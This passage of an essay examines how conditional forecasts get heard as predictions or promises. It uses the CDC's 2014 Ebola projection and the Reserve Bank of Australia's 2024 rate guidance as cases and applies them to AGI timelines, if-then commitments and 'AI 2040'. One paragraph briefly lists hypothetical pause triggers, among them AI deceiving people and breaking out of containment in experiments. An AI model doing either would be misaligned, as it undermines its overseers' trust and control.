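Reported cases in the two countries were doubling about every 20 days. Meltzer and his colleagues estimated that "without additional interventions or changes in community behavior" the total would reach about 550,000 by 20 January 2015. To allow for unreported cases, they multiplied this by 2.5, which gave the widely quoted 1.4 million. They derived the factor by comparing their model's estimate of beds in use with experts' estimates of the actual number.

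In BuzzFeed News' *What Are The Chances 1.4 Million People Will Really Get Ebola?*, Meltzer called the correction "a first go at it". It was reasonable, since *Characterizing the dynamics underlying global spread of epidemics* later estimated that about 30% of cases around Monrovia, Liberia's capital, reached the official count in mid-August, which implies a factor slightly above three.

The CDC team also projected that the epidemic would be almost over by 20 January if about 70% of patients were in isolation by late December. New cases would peak at 1,335 a day if the expansion of treatment units began on 23 September, and at 4,178 a day if it began a month later. Governments had already promised help, and the team wrote in its abstract that as this help arrived, the higher projections would "become very unlikely".

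### Who dropped the condition?

When the CDC released the projection on 23 September, its director, Tom Frieden, said in a statement that the estimates left out everything governments had done or planned since August (CDC (2014)). But AFP's headline was *US warns Ebola could infect 1.4 million by 2015* (2014), and the article quoted Frieden only at the end, saying he was "confident that the most dire projections are not going to come to pass". A blogger who follows infectious diseases noticed the same pattern elsewhere, writing in *CDC Statements On MMWR Ebola Estimates* (2014) that the CDC's caveats generally appeared "much further down the page".

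Some journalists then treated the condition as a retreat. Scrip's *CDC chief admits 1.4m 'dire' Ebola scenario unlikely* described Frieden as "quick to back away" from the figures, although his agency had published the caveat with them. In November, *US official drops worst-case Ebola estimate* (Stobbe, 2014) reported that the scenario would not happen. Its second paragraph included the words "without more help", but the headline suggested that the CDC had only just stopped believing its own forecast. Newspapers similarly reported that the *AI 2027* authors had "delayed" doomsday, although they had never set a date for it.

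Health officials also helped separate the number from its condition. According to AP's *CDC's top modeler makes estimates and courts controversy*, they highlighted the worst-case figures when asking for money and staff. Meltzer cited President Lyndon Johnson's supposed remark to an economist, "Ranges are for cattle," to defend giving a single number.

### How large was the miss?

AP called the estimate 65 times too high, comparing 1.4 million with the roughly 21,000 cases that West Africa had reported by mid-January. But the CDC's 1.4 million included unreported cases and left out Guinea, which the 21,000 included. A fairer comparison is between the 550,000 cases projected without correcting for underreporting and the roughly 18,000 reported in Liberia and Sierra Leone. By that measure, the projection was about 30 times too high.

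All the figures in the table are uncorrected. The December figures come from CDC's *Updating the Estimates of the Future Number of Cases* (2015), and the last reported total is approximate.

| Place and date | Projected without further action | Reported | Projected ÷ reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberia, 31 October 2014 | 23,000 | 6,525 | 3.5 |
| Liberia, 27 December 2014 | 226,000 | 8,012 | 28 |
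| Sierra Leone, 27 December 2014 | 7,600 | 9,409 | 0.8 |
| Both countries, January 2015 | 550,000 | about 18,000 | about 30 |

*Mathematical modeling of the West Africa Ebola epidemic* (Chretien, Riley and George, 2015) reports that the three affected countries had had more than 28,000 cases and 11,000 deaths by November 2015, when the epidemic was nearly over. The number of cases was about a twentieth of what the CDC had projected for just two of those countries by January 2015.

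The scenario with more isolation came much closer. The blog emptywheel read the CDC's projection for it as 25,000 to 30,000 actual cases by 20 January, and complained that the media had paid it less attention. Multiplying the reported cases for 27 December by the CDC's correction factors at the time, 1.5 for Liberia and 2.0 for Sierra Leone, gives about 31,000. The agreement is partly luck, because the factors were rough and the real response did not follow the scenario's timetable, but it still suggests that the CDC had a fair idea of what a large response could achieve.

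### The quarrel in *Nature*

*Models overestimate Ebola cases* (Butler, 2014), a news article in *Nature*, reported that mathematical models had "failed to accurately project the outbreak's course". For example, Alessandro Vespignani and his collaborators had forecast 6,900 to 34,400 cases in Liberia by 24 October. The reported total on 25 October was 6,535. Vespignani replied that his model was a worst-case scenario in which containment had no effect.

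In *Ebola*, a letter to the same journal, Rivers (2014) objected that Butler had misrepresented the models' purpose. She and her co-authors argued that models had helped to inspire the international response, and that case counts below the baseline were early signs that the response was working. Medical Xpress put the argument in a headline, *Outbreak forecasts sometimes wrong because they work* (2014).

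The argument is sound in principle, but a low case count can't prove it. Cases would fall below the baseline projection if the model was good and the response succeeded, but also if the model was too pessimistic. Telling these apart requires separate evidence about what the response did and when.

### How much did the response explain?

The CDC's own modellers, Washington and Meltzer (2015), estimated in *Effectiveness of Ebola Treatment Units and Community Care Centers* that isolating patients in Liberia between 23 September and 31 October had prevented 9,097 cases. Reported cases at the end of October were about 16,500 below the projection, so isolation would explain roughly 55% of the gap.

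This figure probably overstates the effect of the new response. Washington and Meltzer compared what happened with a scenario in which no patients in Liberia were isolated, whereas the original projection had assumed that about 18% were. They also estimated the share in isolation by adjusting it until their model matched the reported cases, so if transmission had fallen for some other reason, they would have attributed the fall to isolation. On the other hand, they did not count anything that happened before 23 September, and new treatment units had opened around Monrovia in August.

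Publishing the projection can explain much less of the miss. Liberia's weekly cases peaked at about 600 in mid-September, about a week before the CDC released its numbers. If they had stayed at 600 a week until 27 December, Liberia would have had about 12,000 cases by then, compared with the 226,000 projected. Almost all of the miss therefore came from exponential growth ending before the headlines appeared.

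The warning may have helped stop growth in cases from resuming. Keiji Fukuda of the World Health Organization (WHO) told AP that it "galvanized countries" to do more. *Modeling in Real Time During the Ebola Response*, by Meltzer, Santibanez and colleagues, puts international aid at about $2.2 billion by March 2015 and lists the model as only one of the reasons US officials recommended a rapid increase in aid. Bruce Aylward, who coordinated WHO's Ebola work, told *Nature* in November that he was "terrified" people would take a plateau in cases to mean the problem was going away. Nobody knows what would have happened if the aid had stopped.

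Sierra Leone fits the success story less well. It also received help, yet it reported more cases than the CDC had projected if no further action were taken. Better reporting could explain the excess, since the projected and actual totals both come to about 19,000 after applying the CDC's correction factors of 2.5 for August and 2.0 for December. But that would mean Sierra Leone had about as many cases as the CDC had projected without further action, even though people were acting. Either the response had achieved little there by December or the projection had been too low.

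Some of the error in the Liberian projection was avoidable. Over the 145 days from the last August data to 20 January, cases multiply by about 150 if they double every 20 days, but by only about 56 if they double every 25 days. Meltzer and his colleagues had tested their model over less than three weeks, where it was within 9% of the reported figures. They warned that a limit of about three months "might be more appropriate", but published a five-month figure. WHO's own projection went only as far as early November, as the Press Herald reported, and forecast about 21,000 cases in the three countries. Around 13,600 had been reported by then, so the forecast was too high by about half.

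Other modellers made similar errors. Chretien and colleagues examined 22 forecasts that assumed no new measures, and 18 were too high. Forecasts that included some slowing of growth had errors about 90% smaller. In *Avoidable errors in the modelling of outbreaks of emerging pathogens*, King, Domenech de Cellès and colleagues (2015) blamed common ways of fitting models to data. These methods can produce large errors and hide them by making forecasters too confident.

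New isolation probably explains no more than about half the gap for Liberia at the end of October. Earlier measures, changes in behaviour and error explain the rest, and the available estimates do not separate them. Changes in behaviour are especially hard to classify. The CDC had assumed there would be none, so they count as a failure of the condition rather than the arithmetic, but the condition was very unlikely to hold because people who see their neighbours dying of Ebola usually become more careful. The 550,000 figure was useful as a measure of what was at stake, but it was little use as a forecast for January.

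Aaron King, who led the study of modelling errors, told AP that people "lose confidence in public health" when dire predictions fail. Frieden denied that the CDC had cried wolf. Neither cited a measurement of trust before and after the projection, so their comments don't show whether it damaged the CDC's credibility.

### "Until 2024 at the earliest"

The Reserve Bank of Australia cut its cash rate, the short-term interest rate it controls, to 0.1% in November 2020. On 2 February 2021 its board announced that it would not raise the rate until inflation was "sustainably" between 2% and 3%, which would require a tight labour market and faster wage growth. It added that it "does not expect these conditions to be met until 2024 at the earliest".

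Many Australians heard the board's rule about its own behaviour and its forecast about the economy as a single promise that rates would not rise before 2024. The bank's governor, Philip Lowe, replied "I haven't pledged anything" when a journalist asked him that same month about a "3 to 4 year pledge".

Inflation then rose much faster than the bank had forecast. On 3 May 2022 the board decided that the economy had met its conditions, and raised the rate by a quarter of a percentage point. By its own judgement the bank had kept to its rule, but the increase came at least 20 months earlier than it had forecast. The bank could fairly tell people that they had mistaken a forecast for a promise, but not that it had made no forecast.

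Lowe at first defended himself by pointing to the caveats, according to AFR's *Lowe apologises for interest rate guidance* (2022). On 28 November 2022 he apologised to a Senate committee for the position people were in after acting on what the bank had told them. In remarks quoted by the NZ Herald, he said "People did not hear the caveats" and called this "a failure on our part".

### How a condition turned into a promise

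Two weeks earlier, the bank had published its own account of what went wrong. The Reserve Bank of Australia's *Review of the RBA's Approach to Forward Guidance* concluded that a date was easier to understand and remember than a set of economic conditions. The bank had repeated "2024" so often that public discussion centred on that year. The conditions had also grown more complicated. The bank had to explain the word "sustainably", and when Lowe mentioned 3% wage growth as part of the explanation, some commentators thought the bank had adopted a wage target.

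The phrase "at the earliest" also allowed for rates to rise later than 2024, but not sooner. The board considered describing the uncertainty more fully, but feared that this would "muddy" the message and weaken its effect. It wanted households and businesses to feel confident enough to borrow and spend during the pandemic. A clearer caveat would have weakened the policy, just as a less frightening number might have raised less money to fight Ebola.

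The date was hard to change because the bank was also holding down the interest rate on government bonds that matured in April 2024. Moving the date earlier would have made investors doubt that it would keep doing so. The Australian account mentions no such difficulty for the Bank of Canada, which in April 2021 moved its expected date from 2023 to the second half of 2022. The *AI 2027* team had also kept a year partly because changing it was inconvenient.

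By about February 2021, financial traders were already pricing in some chance that interest rates would rise before 2024, and they grew more sceptical of that date as the year went on. The wider public believed it for longer, so the people who relied on it most were probably those least able to check it.

### What the bank lost and what it changed

The bank reported "considerable reputational damage" but gave no survey or other measure of it. CEDA's *The curious case of RBA forward guidance* (2022) described sharp attacks on the bank's credibility that added weight to calls for an independent review. The government announced one in July 2022, two months after the first rate rise, and the RBA Review (2023) was the first comprehensive outside examination of the bank since the 1990s. A press summary from the Reserve Bank of Australia (2022) lists a *Daily Telegraph* headline about calls for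 Lowe to resign.

These reactions are better evidence of lost trust than anything in the Ebola case, but they don't show why trust was lost. Borrowers whose repayments rise quickly would be angry with a central bank even if it had never mentioned 2024. Other critics thought the bank had waited too long to act, which is a complaint about its judgement, not its wording.

The bank decided that it would normally describe the likely direction of rates over a short period, without dates, and would sometimes give no guidance at all. Any conditions it attached would concern inflation and unemployment, not the forces behind them, such as wages. It would keep publishing forecasts, with more attention to how they might go wrong. It did not rule out stronger guidance in another emergency, but it would be cautious about naming a date and would keep any period the guidance covered short. Dropping dates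 is easier for a bank that meets every few weeks and can change its mind each time than for people who have to decide when to finish a safety plan.

### Which of these does an AGI date resemble?

"Assume AGI by 2027" would err in the same direction as the Ebola projection. If it is wrong, people will have prepared too early. The Australian guidance was a reassurance, and people who trusted it were unprepared when rates rose. Its closest equivalent in AI would be an official telling a ministry that AGI is not expected before 2040. Ursula von der Leyen recalled that EU budget planners had once worked with a date of about 2050. Reassurances like these will do more harm if AGI comes early than an early planning date will if it passes without AGI.

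A forecast of when AGI will arrive is less able than the Ebola projection to prevent what it describes. Isolating patients reduces the number of cases, but writing an emergency plan for AGI does not delay AGI. If 2027 passes without AGI, most people who warned of it can't claim that their warning delayed it unless governments or companies deliberately slowed development, the exception that Lifland and his colleagues allowed for in November. Even then, a slowdown excuses only a delay of plausible length. If companies pause for two months and AGI still hasn't arrived three years later, the pause is a poor explanation.

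The Ebola defence suits warnings of catastrophe better, because safety work might prevent a disaster even if AGI arrives when forecast. But it would need evidence like that for Liberia, where researchers had weekly counts and could check whether the epidemic turned before or after the warning. The absence of a catastrophe will not be enough, since people who never believed in the danger also expected no catastrophe. AI forecasters also have no equivalent of Sierra Leone, a second country with its own projection, where the same model could fail in a different way.

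Dates from AI companies are more like the Reserve Bank's. The bank set the interest rate itself, so people naturally took its expectations as statements of intent. OpenAI's goal of an automated researcher by March 2028 could cause the same confusion, because OpenAI is building it. Kokotajlo has no such control, so nobody could reasonably accuse him of breaking a promise if AGI arrives late.

The remaining similarity arises if listeners make major decisions based on the date. The Australian borrowers had taken on decades of debt, and the Reserve Bank had wanted them to borrow. Someone who gives up a career or stops paying into a pension because an adviser told them to assume AGI by 2027 would be in much the same position. Even if the adviser never called that date likely, they would have good reason to blame the adviser for not making clear that it was meant for contingency planning.

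## Wordings that keep the condition in view

An adviser can urge a ministry to prepare for early AGI without saying "assume AGI by 2027". The table gives five other wordings for an adviser who thinks AGI has a 20% chance of arriving by the end of 2027. The headlines are invented, but real headline writers have distorted claims in similar ways.

| Form | The advice, rewritten | What a headline writer could make of it |
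|---|---|---|
| A range | "Forecasters can't rule out AGI by the end of 2027, and think it will probably arrive before 2040." | "AGI by 2027, forecasters warn" |
| Lead time | "An emergency plan takes a year to write, and nobody can promise us a year's notice of AGI, so start now." | "Ministry told AGI is a year away" |
| If-then | "If an AI can do a research team's work unaided, put the emergency plan into effect." | "Ministry braces for AI to replace scientists" |
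| Several scenarios | "Test the plan against AGI in 2027, in 2035 and after 2050." | "Ministry plans for AGI in 2027" |
| A quiet year explained in advance | "We put AGI by the end of 2027 at 20%. If it doesn't come, we will trust our forecasters slightly less and keep the plan." | "Ministry gives AGI until 2027" |

### A range instead of a year

Ord's main advice in the Forethought essay is to have "broad" timelines rather than short or long ones. Well-informed experts disagree, and he thinks anyone who settles on a narrow range of years must believe that the experts who disagree with them are very unlikely to be seeing things more clearly. His own median for transformative AI is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from three years to a hundred. He believes most people hear a named year as the moment when they may start complaining. If so, a speaker who names a year invites complaints on a date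 the speaker may never have thought likely. He advises people who work on AI risk to be less willing to say things that would discredit them if AI takes a long time.

When a reader asked how to explain this to the public, Ord said he didn't yet know the best way. He suggested saying that the leading forecasters "can't rule out it happening before 2030" but think AGI will probably arrive before 2040. The reader thought this style could work with policymakers, but less well with his friends.

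The sentence is a clear improvement on giving only a year. It contains two dates and makes a weaker claim about the earlier one, so a journalist who quotes only the first half will still print "can't rule out". But those words could mean 2% or 40%. LeClerc and Joslyn found that people made better decisions when they saw a probability, which is a reason to give numbers. Ord's forecast would support saying there is about a one in five chance within five years, and a better than even chance by 2040.

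Ranges can also sound evasive. Ord imagines a smart policymaker hearing Kokotajlo's full forecast and replying that he has "no idea when it will happen", since it could be next year or six presidential terms away. Ord thinks that is a pretty good summary, and much better than "four years". But he expects many ministers who hear about this uncertainty to believe whichever date they prefer. A range accurately describes what the speaker believes, but the speaker still has to explain what to do given the uncertainty.

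A forecast given as a range can usually be tested. Suppose a forecaster says AGI will "probably" arrive before 2040, meaning a 70% chance, and a sceptic puts the chance at 20%. If AGI hasn't arrived by then, a listener who had trusted both equally should lower their confidence in the forecaster from 50% to 27%. But the listener must wait more than thirteen years to find out, and the forecaster may influence many decisions in the meantime.

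### Arguing from how long preparation takes

Stuart Russell, who said that the case for worrying about AI "isn't about imminence", gives a good example of a warning that doesn't depend on an early date. If astronomers found an asteroid due to hit the Earth in 2067, nobody would wait until 2066 to think about it. When to start depends on how long it takes to deflect an asteroid.

The same reasoning works with an uncertain date. On Ord's forecast, a safety programme that began in 2026 and took twelve years would have only an even chance of finishing before transformative AI. So someone whose median forecast is as late as 2038 can still call the work urgent, and an uneventful 2027 would barely weaken the argument. Ord also argues against waiting for the uncertainty to clear up, because it probably won't until the events are upon us, when only the bluntest responses will be left.

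Evidence about lead times is easier to get than evidence about AGI, because officials have written emergency plans before and know roughly how long they take. An adviser who says a plan takes a year can turn out to be wrong within the year. Astronomers can calculate an asteroid's path, but many sceptics doubt that AGI is coming at all. Comparing AGI to an asteroid won't persuade them, because the comparison assumes that AGI is coming.

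The need for lead time is also a weak argument for stopping the whole industry this year, so campaigners who want that would still have to defend an early date for AGI.

### If-then commitments

In the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), Holden Karnofsky explains a way to tie action to what AI can do, an idea he helped develop in 2023. A company or regulator commits in advance that if an AI model has a certain dangerous capability, certain safeguards must be in place. If the safeguards aren't ready, the company delays releasing the model or developing it further.

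Karnofsky's main example concerns chemical and biological weapons. The "tripwire", the capability that triggers the commitment, is the ability to give a malicious person advice that gives them a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon. He suggests that "substantial" might mean above 10%, and that the person might have a college education, $50,000 and six months, but no relevant expertise. A company with such a model could release it only in a form that reliably prevented determined users from getting this advice. It would also have to store the model where terrorists would be very unlikely to steal it. A company that couldn't do both should not even keep the model.

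Two people who disagree completely about timelines can both support this commitment. Someone who expects the capability soon will expect strong safeguards soon, while someone who thinks it is decades away will expect little more than regular tests in the meantime. If a year passes without the capability appearing, neither loses credibility for having supported the commitment.

The dispute shifts from dates to whether the condition has been met. The conclusive test would be to give novices an AI adviser and see whether they could build the weapon, but nobody can run that test responsibly. Testers therefore use easier tasks, such as questions about biology, and reason that a model that fails those would also fail the conclusive test. But a model may do badly because the testers didn't know how to get the best out of it, or do well because it had memorised similar answers. Karnofsky recommends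 leaving a margin by acting when a model seems close to the tripwire.

People can also get used to a capability once it arrives. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a forum post, imagines conditions someone might have written in 2020 for pausing AI development, such as AI that seems to deceive people, AI that breaks out of containment in a toy experiment, and AI with some ability to act on its own. The post argues that companies should now behave as if they had made those commitments. In hindsight, it is easy to pick conditions that have come true, and a sensible person in 2020 might have written stricter ones. But the post shows why the conditions need to be written down before anyone has a product to protect.

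Even a written commitment may not hold. By 2024, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all published policies of roughly this kind, and Anthropic had promised to pause development if its safeguards weren't ready. Karnofsky warned that voluntary promises wouldn't stop companies from racing towards large profits, and suggested that early commitments could include an escape clause for when a less careful rival was close to building more capable models. In February 2026, according to Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses*, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause when it had no significant lead over a competitor.

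OpenAI's threshold had more effect. In August 2026, Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* that the company couldn't rule out that Astra had reached OpenAI's "critical" threshold for cybersecurity risk. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter controls. It began releasing the model in September but gave only a small group of testers access to its full hacking abilities.

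An if-then commitment therefore puts a company's reputation for keeping its word at risk, whereas a missed forecast date makes a forecaster look like a poor judge of the future. If the condition is met and the company carries on regardless, it looks as if it has broken a promise. The Reserve Bank of Australia suffered some of this damage to its reputation even though, by its own account, it had kept to its rule.

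### Several scenarios, and a plan with a year in its title

Planners can also describe several futures without choosing between them. The Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI possible futures* has five core scenarios, each with two endings. The scenarios differ in whether AI that automates research brings rapid progress or progress levels off, and in whether one organisation dominates or many compete.

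How the scenarios differ matters more than how many there are. Both endings of *AI 2027* follow from the same year of fast progress, so they don't show uncertainty about timing. A set that includes a slow-progress scenario does. But readers may still remember only the most frightening scenario, or treat five scenarios as equally likely when their writers don't.

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040*, by Kokotajlo, Lifland and four co-authors. In this scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race, companies make their research public, and the world delays superintelligence until 2040. *AI 2040* calls this course Plan A and contrasts it with Plans B, C, D and S, which cover the other main ways the US might respond.

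The team evidently learned from the trouble over its previous title. Its *AI 2040* launch post says the name is Plan A "because it's a recommendation, not a prediction", and that without government action superintelligence would have arrived in 2030. Kokotajlo told Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, that the scenario was "deliberately a bit optimistic" because it assumed the government would follow the team's recommendations. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Scott Alexander called it "a wish list".

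The authors recommend a plan and add a conditional forecast of its results. They say that what happens after governments adopt the plan is a prediction, and the website's description for search engines calls the whole thing "a detailed forecast and recommendation". If governments ignore the plan, nobody will be able to score the forecast.

Several news outlets kept the distinction:

- In Japan, ITmedia's *「AIがもたらす破滅の回避には米中合意が必要」 レポートが描く人類とAIの生存戦略* told readers that the important point was that Plan A set out what people should do and did not predict what would happen.
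- In Hungary, Qubit's *Kánaán, világvége vagy totális diktatúra?* (2026) reported that the group meant its scenarios as strategy and not prophecy. Its full headline promised "five possible scenarios", so both the number and the doubt survived.
- In Croatia, tportal's *Autor zlokobnog scenarija 'AI 2027' sada ima plan za 'spas čovječanstva'* described a plan for "saving humanity".
- In the United States, Axios' *First look* (2026) had "warning" in its headline, but called the document a "prescription" in its first sentence.

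Others took the plan as a forecast with a new date. A column in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, *На земле только и говорят, что об ИИ*, introduced it as an updated version of Kokotajlo's forecast, but then described the proposed international deal accurately. Twyman wrote in *The Good News* that the "shining moment in the distance was not 2027 but 2040". He counted this as a change of thirteen years and was relieved, after *AI 2027* had filled him with dread.

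Twyman understood that the good outcome depended on wise leaders, but he didn't apply the same condition to the date. In the scenario, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 if nobody intervened, so the comparable change is three years. Calling it thirteen years is the more dangerous mistake, because it turns an urgent proposal into a reason to relax.

Anyone who has seen "AI 2027" will naturally take the title "AI 2040" for the same forecast with a later year. "AI 2040" links to the International Energy Agency's roadmap, *Net Zero by 2050*, as one of its precedents. That title also includes a year, but hardly anyone could mistake it for a prediction, because "net zero" names a goal. "Delay Superintelligence to 2040" would have been a clumsier title than "AI 2040", but much clearer.

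Overall, the coverage was better than that of *AI 2027* in January 2026. The plain label probably helped, as did including it from the first day, whereas the clarifying note on *AI 2027* came more than seven months late. But these few articles aren't a representative sample, and a treaty between Washington and Beijing is hard to mistake for a forecast even without a label.

The authors also opened themselves to a different criticism. Semafor's *View* described the plan as "a bit like a fairy tale", in which leaders set aside politics, self-interest and greed. Kokotajlo told Axios that it was still good to recommend the right thing to an audience that probably wouldn't listen, which is a reasonable answer and one that a forecaster could never give.

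### Saying in advance what a quiet year would mean

In mid-2025, *Consider chilling out in 2028*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposed that people worried about AI doom should seriously reconsider their focus on it if the world in January 2028 still felt "basically like it does today". The author compared this to a stop-loss order, an investor's standing instruction to sell if a price falls too far. The author worried that people would otherwise reach 2028, decide that timelines were a little longer than they had thought, and go on believing that AGI was imminent. The author also suspected that some of the fear came from emotional distress rather than the evidence.

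Agreeing on such a test before anybody knows the result is a good idea, but several people objected to the date. One replied that most of the people they knew with fairly short timelines thought AGI was most likely to arrive between 2032 and 2037. Those people would learn very little if it had not arrived by January 2028. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 15% chance by January 2028 and a 60% chance by January 2034, while a sceptic gives it 2% and 15%. A listener who starts with equal confidence in both should have 46% confidence in the forecaster if AGI has not arrived by the first date, and 32% if it has not arrived by the second. The later date is the better test, but sceptics would have to wait six more years for it.

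Another commenter said that outsiders mostly hear about *AI 2027* and a few similar works, and could reasonably think that 2028 is the agreed test. If nothing has changed by then, people who were frightened by whatever spread most widely should calm down and reconsider. The person who had objected to the date agreed that coverage was biased towards very short timelines. It seems fairest to count a 2028 without AGI heavily against a source that a listener heard as promising AGI by then, and only slightly against forecasters who said 2035.

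According to another reply, if AI looks much the same in 2028, that is evidence that AGI is further away, but hardly any evidence about how dangerous it will be when it comes. A slowdown in research progress, even as companies used increasingly capable coding software, would be better news about danger because it would suggest that AI was unlikely to improve itself suddenly.

Commenters also proposed signs to watch for before 2028. One was whether OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenues kept growing enough through 2025 and 2026 to pay for larger systems. So far they have. Another was whether companies would commit in 2027 or 2028 to training systems that use five gigawatts of power, which is still undecided. Signs like these are more useful than asking whether the world "feels" the same, which the author admitted they couldn't define precisely.

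The author asked whether the *AI 2027* team had believed in such an early date or wanted to scare people into acting. A team member answered, "Yes, I honestly thought the timeline was that short," and later pointed to the footnote with the longer medians. The reply is to the team's credit, and it rules out later defending 2027 as a mere planning assumption.

Forecasters can also grade their own predictions, as Lifland and Kokotajlo did with *AI 2027*'s predictions for 2025. A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog accused Kokotajlo of telling everyone "there's a year left", which Kokotajlo called uncharitable because the team had never been that confident. The reader replied that he was far from the only person to hear it that way, and suggested a tracker on the front page showing how the forecast was changing. The *AI 2027* foreword links to the latest forecasts, but a chart beside the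 title would also reach people who don't click the link.

A good record may not make someone's other ideas more convincing. Another reader of the blog recalled Peter Schiff, an investment broker who had warned about the American housing bubble since 2006. As the reader remembers it, television networks invited him constantly after the crash, until people decided he was an ideologue and stopped listening.

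### Does a warning need a vivid year?

Kokotajlo and colleagues have a serious argument for being specific. They complained that claims about the future are "often frustratingly vague", and tried to be as concrete and quantitative as possible, even though this meant describing only one of many futures. Readers can check a detailed forecast for mistakes in a way they can't check a remark that AI may one day be important.

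Ord objects that a single number misrepresents what the forecaster believes. Kokotajlo's forecast, for example, is very wide, and "four years" would misrepresent it. Ord praises Kokotajlo for publishing his probabilities in full.

A set of probabilities can satisfy both, because it is just as specific as a year. Critics can test three claims in "10% by 2027, 50% by 2030, 90% by some date after 2050". When Lifland and Kokotajlo checked *AI 2027* in February 2026, they graded predictions about benchmarks, revenue and computing power, which they could have published under any title.

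Naming a year may have brought *AI 2027* more attention. It had almost a million visitors within weeks, and both Axios and tportal report that Vice-President Vance read it. It also had a famous co-author and an exciting plot, so nobody can say how much of the attention was due to the date. The heads of three leading AI companies signed the 2023 extinction statement, which had no date. In the discussion about 2028, one commenter argued that early forecasts spread because they are surprising, and that this is unlikely to give them the amount of attention they deserve. Another wanted to help write something as detailed as *AI 2027* for longer timelines, which would give journalists a vivid alternative.

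Headline writers will always shorten things, so the condition has to fit in very few words. "May" survived in the November headline that Croxton's publishers quoted, and "Plan A" survived in much of the coverage of *AI 2040*. An adviser can do nearly as well by replacing "assume AGI by 2027" with "prepare in case AGI arrives by 2027". With "in case", the adviser asks people to get ready without telling them what to expect. The phrase gives no probability, so the next sentence should give one, such as "We think there is a 20% chance."
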